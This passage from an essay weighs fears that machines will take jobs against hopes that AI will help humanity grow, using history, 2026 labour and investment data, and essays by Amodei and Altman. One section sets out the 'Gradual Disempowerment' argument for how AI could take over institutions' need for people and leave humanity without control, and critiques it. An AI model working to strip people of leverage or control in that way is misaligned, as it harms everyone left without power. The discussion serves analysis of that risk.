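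The two diagnoses led to different predictions. If machines had made millions of people unemployable, extra spending would have pushed up prices without putting them to work. Congress cut taxes in early 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.0% that August to 3.8% in February 1966. Young, unskilled and black workers, whom the committee had expected cybernation to shut out, gained jobs faster than others. The Vietnam War complicates the evidence, because it raised spending and took young men out of the labour market. The committee had also already warned that military budgets were hiding the problem. Even so, employers clearly found work for people the committee had thought unemployable.

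The commission differed from the committee more in its diagnosis than in its remedies. It recommended starting with half a million public jobs for people ordinary employers wouldn't hire. It also wanted a minimum family income, and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the government pays families whose income falls below a set level.

Congress adopted only pieces of this. Researchers tested negative income taxes from 1968, and Richard Nixon's plan for a family income floor passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate. In 1974 the federal government began paying an income to poor people who were elderly, blind or disabled. A public jobs programme grew to roughly 700,000 places in the late 1970s before Ronald Reagan's government ended it. The tax credit that Congress introduced in 1975 for poor working families goes only to people with earnings, so it strengthened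 the link between jobs and income that the committee had wanted to break.

The memorandum's forecast of vanishing work was badly wrong. Unemployment averaged 3.5% in 1969, and the number of jobs in the country grew from about 69 million when the committee wrote to more than 160 million by 2023. The memorandum was more accurate about people who stop looking for work. In the mid-1960s, about 97% of American men aged 25 to 54 had a job or were looking for one, and the share has since fallen to about 89%. Economists disagree about how much of that fall is due to machines.

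### From horses to the 47%

Wassily Leontief, an economist who won the Nobel prize in 1973, thought the long record of employment recovering after mechanisation proved little. In a 1983 lecture he compared workers with horses. Tractors had first reduced the role of horses in farming and then eliminated it, and he expected computers to do the same to the role of people in production. Ricardo had also written about horses, but in his example they were the new technology that replaced workers. A farmer who employed 100 men might find it profitable to feed horses with the food that had supported 50 of the men.

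The number of horses in America grew through the railway age, since goods still had to get to and from the station. It peaked in the 1910s, when the country had about 26 million horses and mules, and by 1960 about 3 million were left. Yet an observer in 1900 could have cited a century of steam engines as proof that horses would always find work.

The comparison has limits. Horses offered little except muscle, while people who lose one kind of work can learn another. People also vote, own property and decide what to buy. Of these differences, only the ability to learn affects whether employers will need people, but votes and property affect whether people can live well if employers don't. Leontief's own detailed forecast was also much milder than his metaphor. In a 1986 study, he and Faye Duchin calculated that heavy automation would let the American economy of 2000 produce the same goods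 with about 12% fewer workers.

After the financial crisis, a far larger estimate revived the fear. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, put about 47% of American jobs at high risk from computers. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first read the official task descriptions of 70 occupations and judged whether computer-controlled equipment could do the whole job. They then trained a statistical classifier on those judgements and nine measures of what each job demanded, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. The 47% is the share of American employees in occupations with a probability above 0.7.

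Frey and Osborne's figure estimates the share of jobs that machines might become able to do, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear. Of the three effects, they estimated only the possible size of displacement. Many people still took the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would go, and *The Economist* later called Frey "an accidental doom-monger", according to the encyclopedia article *Carl Benedikt Frey*. The New Statesman reports that one of the chief designers of Finland's basic income trial cited the study. It also reports that in 2018 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, put only 10% of American jobs at high risk. The OECD's researchers looked at what individual workers did, and people with the same job title often do different things.

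*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared the scores with changes in employment and wages in 70 occupations between 2019 and 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk group and 6% in the middle group, and rose by 8% in the low-risk group. It fell most among telemarketers (51%) and rose most among models (131%), both high-risk occupations. Wages rose in all three groups.

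These figures modestly support Frey and Osborne's ranking, but they don't support predictions of an apocalypse. The averages count every occupation equally, regardless of how many people work in it. If the occupation "models" were excluded, the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as for the middle group. The period also includes the pandemic, and the occupations were not a random sample, because Broady and colleagues took them from lists of the jobs most and least suited to AI assistance.

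Some of the scores also look wrong now because Frey and Osborne treated creative and social skills as barriers to automation. They rated writers and editors as safe, but these are now among the occupations where AI is most useful. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* reports that when they looked again in 2023, they still expected such bottlenecks to prevent the complete replacement of workers. But they were judging systems like GPT-4, and later ones can do much more.

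### Why the fear returns

In *Narrative Economics* (2019), the Yale economist Robert Shiller treats popular stories about the economy as epidemics. A story spreads only while people start telling it faster than others lose interest. An old story can spread again when somebody gives it a new name or a vivid example. In Shiller's account, the story that machines will take all the jobs has come back in this way with robots, then automation, then artificial intelligence. He also suggests that the story itself may have deepened the Depression of the 1930s by leading Americans who expected machines to take their jobs to put off buying things.

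His evidence is largely counts of words and phrases in newspapers and books. These can show when people talked about machines and jobs, but they can't easily show whether the talk changed anyone's spending, because when unemployment is high, people both talk about it more and spend less.

A simpler explanation is that people blame machines when work is scarce, because a new machine is easier to see than weak demand. The dates fit. The Luddites rose during a wartime trade slump, Keynes wrote at the start of the Depression, and the Triple Revolution memorandum followed years of high unemployment. When Frey and Osborne published, American unemployment was still above 7%. The latest return of the fear is an exception. It took hold after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and American unemployment in early 2023 was at its lowest for more than fifty years, so this time people seem to be reacting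 to the machines themselves.

Job losses are also easier to describe than job gains. Reporters can visit a closed mill and interview the people who worked there, for whom the story of machines taking jobs is usually true. They cannot interview people in jobs that do not exist yet, such as web designers in 1964.

### If machines can do the new work

Past recoveries depended on people doing something that machines couldn't. Spinning machines created work for weavers because no machine could yet weave well. The firm with an elasticity of 3 took on 17 more workers because each unit still needed 60% of the old labour. If a later machine cut labour per unit by 90% and halved the price, sales would rise eightfold, but employment would still fall from 100 workers to 80. If units needed no labour, higher sales would not bring back any jobs.

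New tasks would then have to make up the difference, and advanced AI could break that pattern. A power loom couldn't repair itself, keep the mill's accounts or design next year's cloth. A system that matches skilled people across most tasks might do the new jobs as soon as they appear, as Theobald and Boggs predicted in 1964. This has never been tested, because every earlier machine did only a narrow range of work. The recoveries are good evidence that economies can absorb narrow machines, given time, but much weaker evidence that they can absorb a machine that learns new work faster than a person can retrain.

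People might still keep working. Customers may want a human nurse, priest or footballer. Computing power is also limited, so firms may reserve AI for the most valuable tasks and pay people to do the rest, even if AI would do those better too. But no employer will pay a person much more than a machine would cost for the same work, and that cost could fall below what a person needs to live on. The history of handloom weavers shows that wages can fall sharply without many jobs disappearing. There were still more than 200,000 weavers in the early 1830s, but their real wages had fallen to about a quarter of the peak.

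In a letter to McCulloch in June 1821, Ricardo wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour does, "there would be no demand for labor", and nobody could consume anything without owning or hiring a machine. To survive, the people George Eliot imagined being put out of work by machines would then need shares in the machines, or something like the guaranteed income that the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution proposed in 1964.

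## Is advanced AI becoming an economic burden?

Ricardo, George Eliot and the committee of 1964 all worried about machines that work well. People who call AI an economic burden today often also complain that it will never earn back what companies are spending on it. Greater success for AI would reduce this second problem but make the first one worse.

A rough calculation shows how AI revenue is connected to job losses. The consultancy Bain estimates that the build-out of data centres will require $2 trillion a year in AI revenue by 2030, as *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* reports. Suppose all of this revenue came from employers replacing staff with AI that cost half as much. Workers would then lose $4 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of what American employers now spend on pay and benefits. If employers replaced only a tenth as many people, workers would lose $400 billion, but AI companies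 would collect only $200 billion, a tenth of what they need. In practice, customers are spread around the world and many use AI without dismissing anyone, so AI companies could earn the $2 trillion with far fewer job losses. But if AI took most people's jobs, AI companies would almost certainly earn a lot, unless competition drove the price of AI down to almost nothing.

Both complaints could still be right about different people or different years. Software that can't replace accountants until 2033 won't help a company repay its lenders in 2029. Many British investors lost their money on railways in the 1840s, yet the lines carried passengers for generations. A firm can also dismiss staff to fund AI that doesn't yet do their work, so people can lose their jobs even if the investment fails.

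### Amodei's forecast and the latest figures

In a May 2025 interview, Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 evidence review by a Stanford economics institute, repeats the warning but omits "entry-level", which expands it to half of all white-collar jobs.

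Unemployment has stayed low so far. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4%, because the labour force shrank by 178,000. Job growth this year has averaged a weak 71,000 a month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). But the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that even the past three months' average of 47,000 a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising, since net immigration is close to zero.

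For unemployment to reach even 10% by May 2030, the number of Americans out of work would have to grow by about 240,000 every month from now on. That is possible, since the rate doubled from 5% to 10% in less than two years after December 2007, though a financial crisis caused that increase, not AI.

Companies increasingly say that AI is behind their job cuts. American employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, the highest total for that month since 2022, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 20,992 of these to AI, and 142,393 since January, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Over the year, cuts attributed to AI rose by 160% while total announced cuts fell by 41%. Companies citing AI now include insurers and makers of consumer goods.

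Still, 142,393 cuts in eleven months is about 13,000 a month, and American employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Some of the announced cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. SIEPR suspects that some firms blame AI for cuts meant to pay for AI investment or to shed people they hired too freely during the pandemic. But Challenger's count leaves out jobs that companies decide not to fill, and human resources managers told researchers that AI affects those decisions more than it affects layoffs.

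### Young people in exposed jobs

Payroll records can show jobs that went unfilled. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, and followed employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

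Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% between 2022 and June 2026 in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Older workers show no such gap, and employment in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10% for people between 35 and 49.

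Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that firms were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The decline in young workers' employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Anthropic's model Claude, and did not appear to the same degree where people mostly use Claude to help them with a task. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office work would not obviously hit the first group of occupations harder.

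Overall employment can be healthy despite a 19% shortfall for one group. The two most exposed groups included 57% of the young workers in 2022, so a gap of 21 percentage points in those groups equals about 12% of young people's jobs. Since people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, the missing jobs are at most 1.2% of the total. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% over the same period.

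Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that they have not shown AI to be the cause, and they report several results that weaken their case. For example, the most exposed occupations gained 13 percentage points on the least exposed during the pandemic and have since lost 30, so 13 points of the fall only reversed the earlier gain. But the other 17 points were a further loss, and the decline continued for more than three years after the gain had been erased.

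Education is a bigger problem. Young workers' employment growth was 18 points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference halved to 9 points once the researchers accounted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. Something other than AI may be hurting graduates, such as the schooling they missed in the pandemic. Or the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is especially good at what people learn from textbooks.

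The comparison with a large government survey is the most worrying. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll sample but 2 points in the survey, and the margin of error on the survey's estimate includes zero. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. The decline may therefore be real at big companies and much smaller elsewhere.

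### Studies that find little effect

The timing also suggests that AI is not the whole explanation. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls in earlier work, the decline for young workers became notable only in 2024. By then AI had improved and more firms were using it, so SIEPR considers a direct effect more plausible from that year on.

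Most studies find that AI has had very little effect on employment across the workforce as a whole. Since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of American workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, which summarises a study with Yale's Budget Lab, reports that the share of people in the occupations most at risk from AI stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. That share should have shrunk if AI were automating jobs at scale.

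A large Danish study by economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked workers' use of AI to employment records. People who used it spent their time differently and took on different tasks, but their employment, hours and earnings hadn't changed. In US Census data, only 5% of firms report any effect of AI on employment, with as many gains as losses. Another study found that firms buying AI systems employed 10% more people two years later, but growing firms can afford more software, so AI may not have caused the growth.

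These findings conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. Statistics on unemployment by occupation generally classify people by their last job, so they don't place graduates who have never had a job in any occupation. A study of people already at work also misses those who were never hired. Unemployment among recent American graduates rose 1.6 points in three years, to 5.6% in early 2026.

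AI has most likely reduced the hiring of young people for some office jobs, by an uncertain amount, but has not yet caused a general loss of work. Job losses are behind the pace Amodei forecast, though this does not refute his forecast. If the gap for young workers kept widening by about four points a year, it would reach roughly 35% by mid-2030, well short of half. That projection assumes a steady rate and could easily be wrong. Only about a fifth of American firms use AI by the Census Bureau's count, most of them for a few tasks. The Danish study covered workers with much weaker systems than those now on sale.

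### Will the spending pay for itself?

The four biggest cloud companies spent just over $200 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024 and were on track for nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026). "Hyperscaler" is the industry's word for a company that rents out computing on this scale. They have promised far more for later years:

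- In July, The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* gave the total in its title.
- The bank Morgan Stanley counted about $3 trillion for seven companies, none of it on their balance sheets, plus $770 billion in debts and leases that were, as Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports.
- The Bank of England puts the total exposure of six hyperscalers at just over $4 trillion. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, explains that this includes existing debt, leases, purchase contracts and guarantees.

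These counts overlap, so adding them together would count some amounts twice. They are also not estimates of losses, since a company that promises to rent a data centre for 15 years will get 15 years of computing in return. The risk is that the company won't find customers for the computing and will still have to pay the rent.

Anthropic is one such customer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that its revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year before. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion is misleading because most of it is an accounting charge. The charge arose because notes convertible into Anthropic shares had gone up in value, which happens when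 investors think more of a company.

Anthropic's operating loss includes $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity, without which it would have made about $1.4 billion. The company mainly blames the high price of computing that it rents at short notice. That high price is a sign of a shortage of data centres, rather than the surplus that bubbles end with. But Anthropic also lost about $600 million in revenue to lower prices and discounts between the two quarters, as one would expect if competition were passing the gains from AI to its customers.

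Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Whether this is reckless depends almost entirely on growth. Anthropic's sales grew by 47% in the quarter, and if they kept growing at that rate, the company alone would take in Bain's $2 trillion a year before the end of 2028. At 10% a quarter, it would reach that figure in about 2035. No company of this size has ever sustained 47% quarterly growth, and Anthropic's growth rate had already fallen to that level from 144% in one quarter.

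Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compares the spending to the early years of the company's cloud business, which also had to build before its customers arrived. That business now brings in more than $40 billion a quarter. The comparison is partly fair, but Amazon could have written off its first data centres without much trouble, and the present ones cost many times more. AI chips also lose their value quickly, so a data centre that went ten years without customers would need new chips, unlike a railway that opened ten years too early and still had its track.

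### How a loss would spread

When internet companies' shares collapsed in 2000, investors lost trillions of dollars but the American recession was mild. The housing crash of 2008 did far more damage, largely because people and banks had borrowed to buy. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and its value later falls to $7 billion. If shareholders paid for all of it, they lose $3 billion and no one else loses anything. If they put in $2 billion and borrowed the rest, they lose all of it and the lenders lose $1 billion, which the lenders may owe to someone else.

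AI companies have paid for most of their equipment out of profits, but they are borrowing more. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that bonds issued by hyperscalers for AI will more than double this year to over $305 billion, about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. With chip makers and data-centre operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government.

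The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". "Circular" describes deals in which a cloud company invests, say, $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the cloud company's computers. The cloud company then reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid anything. OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the major cloud companies hold, according to *Ookla*, an article on AI outages from the engineering society IEEE ComSoc. If either developer failed to pay, several of its suppliers would lose expected income at once.

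The damage could then spread. A cloud company that loses a large customer cancels new leases, and a data-centre operator that borrowed against those leases can't repay. Its lenders may be banks, insurers or private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system. Lenders that lose money lend less to everyone, including firms that have never used AI. Some investors who bought with borrowed money must sell other assets to repay it, and prices fall further. Households whose pensions and savings have shrunk spend less. Builders and electricians lose work as construction stops, and the economy loses the AI investment that the Bank credits with supporting growth around the world.

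The Bank also notes that governments carry more debt than before, so they would have less room to respond. But it found that spillovers between markets had been limited since July, and that the British financial system had coped well with repeated swings in investors' hopes for AI. The biggest cloud companies are very profitable and could absorb heavy losses before their lenders suffered. The operators and smaller firms with one or two customers are the more worrying borrowers.

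AI investment may cost other people money even if it succeeds. The Bank thinks the demand for capital to fund it may be pushing up interest rates worldwide. If so, a family with a new mortgage is already paying slightly more because of data centres. However, the Bank attributes the recent rise in British rates mainly to energy prices and solid growth.

### Gradual disempowerment

Suppose instead that the investment pays off, because AI really can do most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that humanity could then lose control of its future without any sudden takeover or hostile machine. Eliot's narrator thought that useless people would decline in body, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think they would lose their influence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

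1. Companies, governments and other institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
2. AI gradually takes over these roles, because any institution that goes on relying on people falls behind its rivals.
3. Institutions then have less reason to care what people want.
4. Votes, laws and property don't make up for this, because whoever controls the AI gains the means to shape them.
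5. People therefore lose their influence for good, and perhaps the means to live.

Employment figures show that the second step has hardly begun, but some people in the industry still consider it certain. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, said in an interview that nearly everyone will become permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, takes the loss of leverage seriously but doubts that mass unemployment is inevitable, because she expects political opposition and technical bottlenecks. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. A financial crash or angry voters could interrupt that progress.

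The third step might work through taxes. The American federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls. If wages collapsed, it would have to tax AI companies instead, and officials would have to worry more about keeping those companies than about keeping workers content. Countries rich in oil offer a rough precedent, because a government funded by oil can ignore its taxpayers, and several do. Norway, an exception, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built while people had power can outlast the source of that power. But Norway still needs its citizens to teach, nurse and police, so it is only a partial test.

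Force may matter more than money. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. An army or police force of machines would end that dependence, possibly while most civilians still had jobs.

One objection to the first step is that institutions already serve many people they don't need as workers. About half of all Americans have no job, including children and pensioners, and pensioners receive some of the government's most generous benefits because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes count only because officials, judges and soldiers respect the result, and that pensioners have working children who could still go on strike. That is plausible, but it makes the argument depend on the fourth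 step, which is the least certain, since rich people already spend heavily on politics and often lose.

Companies need customers, but that may not keep most people from becoming poor, because businesses can sell to one another and to the owners of AI. An economy could grow quickly by building data centres, power stations and rockets that ordinary people never use. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the argument as a flowchart, in which this path leads to people being unable to afford what they need to survive.

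An economy run by advanced AI should produce enough to support everyone. A fifth of America's present output, divided equally, would already give every resident about $18,000 a year, and output should grow far larger. Whether people received a share would depend on who had the power to refuse to cooperate. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people have this power because employers and governments need them, workers would do best to secure a legal claim to the income from AI while they are still needed.

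## What supports the story that AI will help humanity grow?

People who tell the human-growth story look forward to the same wealth that Kulveit and colleagues fear could leave people powerless. In this story, "growth" may mean a larger economy, more knowledge and better health, or people who can do more themselves. These don't always arrive together. If a clinic buys an AI system that finds tumours better than its doctors do, its patients might live longer, but national income would hardly change and the doctors might slowly forget how to read a scan.

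The computer scientists who told this story in the 1960s wanted to improve people's own abilities. The company heads who tell it now mostly promise wealth, knowledge and health, and expect AI to do much of the work itself.

### A partner and a clerk

In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. Once, he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their data before he could see the answer, which then took only a few seconds.

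Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed that computers take over the preparation that filled about 85% of his working time. People would set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the results, while machines calculated, plotted graphs and tested the hypotheses against data. If a computer had done all his preparation instantly, he could have done nearly seven times as much work (1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7). That was the upper limit, because the remaining 15% would have taken him as long as before. He had studied only himself, and hoped he wasn't typical.

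Licklider compared the partnership to a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree can't reproduce without the insect, which can't eat without the tree. He distinguished the partnership from tools that merely extend the body, such as the machines Butler described as limbs, and from automated systems in which people do only the jobs that engineers failed to automate. But he didn't expect it to last, so his version of the human-growth story eventually leads into the evolutionary story. He conceded that machines would probably out-think people in the distant future, and cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little military thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He thought those years would be the most creative in history.

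Douglas Engelbart, an engineer in California who later invented the computer mouse, was more interested in what people would have to learn. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) describes an architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The architect tries out walls and windows on a steep site, and the clerk calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect still decides what to do about the reflection.

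Engelbart wanted to improve a whole system: a person, their tools, language and methods, and the training needed to use them. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) illustrates this with an imaginary typewriter that can copy passages from old drafts at the sweep of a pen. Because copying is quick, a writer can put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, and so can follow more complicated lines of thought. This small mechanical improvement changes how the person thinks, provided they learn to work in a new way.

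Engelbart also doubted that a lack of intelligence held people back. But the best-known people telling the story today treat intelligence as the limiting factor and propose to manufacture it.

### Three promises

Marc Andreessen tells this story in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which lists Engelbart among his patron saints. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI tell it too, Dario Amodei in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and Sam Altman in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025).

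| | Andreessen | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Goods as cheap as pencils, and 50 billion people or more | Most diseases defeated and lifespans doubled, 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | Abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s |
| Mechanism | Free markets and technology, with AI as a "universal problem solver" | Millions of copies of an AI that outdoes the best scientists | AI that speeds up AI research, and robots that build robots |
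| Conditions | Nobody slows it down | Developers control the risks, democracies keep the lead, and rich countries share the benefits | Researchers first make AI reliably act as people want, then companies spread it cheaply and widely |

Andreessen argues that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He says only technology can sustain growth forever, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited. In his account, markets then turn better technology into lower prices, which work like a pay rise for everyone who buys the goods. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors and their companies keep only about 2% of the value they create. But the other 98% is a net total for the rest of society, so some people can still lose heavily, as the handloom weavers did. Andreessen also uses David Ricardo's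 theory of trade to argue that markets guarantee high employment at any level of technology. His manifesto names Ricardo as a patron saint but omits Ricardo's later view that machinery can harm workers.

Andreessen calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had nobody held it back, "a form of murder". He counts only the harm from delay. A regulator who approves a good drug late also causes deaths, but few people call drug trials murder, because approving a harmful drug early causes deaths too.

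Amodei explains the mechanism much more carefully. He imagines an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and runs in millions of copies, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He then considers how far extra intelligence would help with each task. More pilots do little for an air force that is short of planes, and more intelligence likewise does little when something else is the limit. Experiments take time, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits change slowly, and nobody can break the laws of physics.

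Amodei thinks biology could go ten times faster. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year, often a new technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. A few people make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that biology is short of talented researchers, and that AI could fill the gap. He expects 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but not 100 years in one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

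The CRISPR example supports Amodei less than it seems to. In the 1980s CRISPR was one odd fact among thousands, and only hindsight shows which of them were worth pursuing. Scientists reported using it to edit DNA in 2012, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023, so a lack of clever people was not the only cause of the delay. Amodei answers that very effective drugs get approved faster, as the covid vaccines were in nine months. He may be right about such drugs, but the covid trials also had tens of thousands of volunteers and plenty of infections to study, which trials for a rare cancer would not.

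His case for doubling the lifespan is weaker. He points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling would continue the trend. But as he acknowledges, most of that gain came from preventing deaths in childhood. A lifespan of 150 would require slowing ageing itself, and nobody has come close to slowing it that much in people.

Amodei is less sure that the benefits would reach poor countries. His "dream scenario" is that their economies grow by 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 a head would become about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, which is roughly China's level now. Catching up would therefore take the full ten years, and longer if the 20% refers to the whole economy, since the region's population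 is growing by about 2.5% a year. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, and says he has no clear answer to how people would earn a living once AI could do everything cheaply. He worries less about their sense of purpose, which he thinks comes mainly from relationships, though much of the public rejects a world without work.

Altman's argument relies on feedback loops. If AI lets researchers do a decade's work in a year, they will build better AI, which will speed up their work again. Robots could mine minerals and run factories to make more robots, and automated data centres would bring the cost of intelligence down towards the cost of electricity. Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks the world will get rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. By March 2026 he was less reassuring. *Sam Altman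 admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports him as saying that nobody knows what to do about it.

Altman's first condition is making AI reliably act as people want over the long term, and his second is then spreading it widely. Nobody has met the first condition, yet OpenAI already serves hundreds of millions of people. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Altman is trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it won't be. Amodei's and Altman's essays both describe what happens if things go right, so they are poor guides to how likely that is.

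### What AI has delivered

Altman predicted that 2026 would probably bring AI systems capable of novel insights, and it did. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*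 (2026). Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems, such as some kinds of scheduling, computers can't practically find even slightly better approximations than the standard ones.

These results add a lot to knowledge and show that AI can do more than rearrange what people already knew. But mathematics is the easiest place for Amodei's geniuses to succeed, because it needs no laboratory, patients or permits, and a computer can check the answer. All three results came with versions in Lean, a programming language used to check proofs. A biologist with an equally brilliant idea would still have to grow cells to test it.

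*Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which Microsoft AI's diagnostic system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could consult reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The second comparison matters more because most patients' cases are not as unusual as those in the journal. If the result held up in a real emergency department, the system would correctly diagnose about 33 more of every hundred such patients than the physicians would.

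The result might not carry over to real patients, who forget symptoms, describe them badly and arrive all at once. A correct diagnosis also improves someone's health only if a treatment exists and the person can get it. But the gap is 33 percentage points, so the benefit could shrink a lot without disappearing.

The most informative economic figures come from software, where AI arrived early and needs no regulator's approval. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

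The arithmetic of Licklider's working day explains how this can happen. Suppose coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast. The time for the whole release falls to

0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, so the team can put out 30% more. If AI made coding instantaneous, the team could still put out only 56% more, because someone has to decide what to build, review it, test it and sell it. The 36% is not a measurement, only the share that makes the two findings fit together. But it shows why a spectacular gain in one task can become a modest one by the end of the process. AI could do much better by taking over the other 64% too, and companies are trying to make it do so.

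The figure for downloads points to a different limit, which is users' time. A thirtieth weather app adds little to anyone's life, even if it cost nothing to write. But downloads don't include improvements to existing programs or software that a firm writes for itself.

### Solving and understanding

Many mathematicians dispute that solved problems are the right measure of progress. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, said that AI companies harm the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

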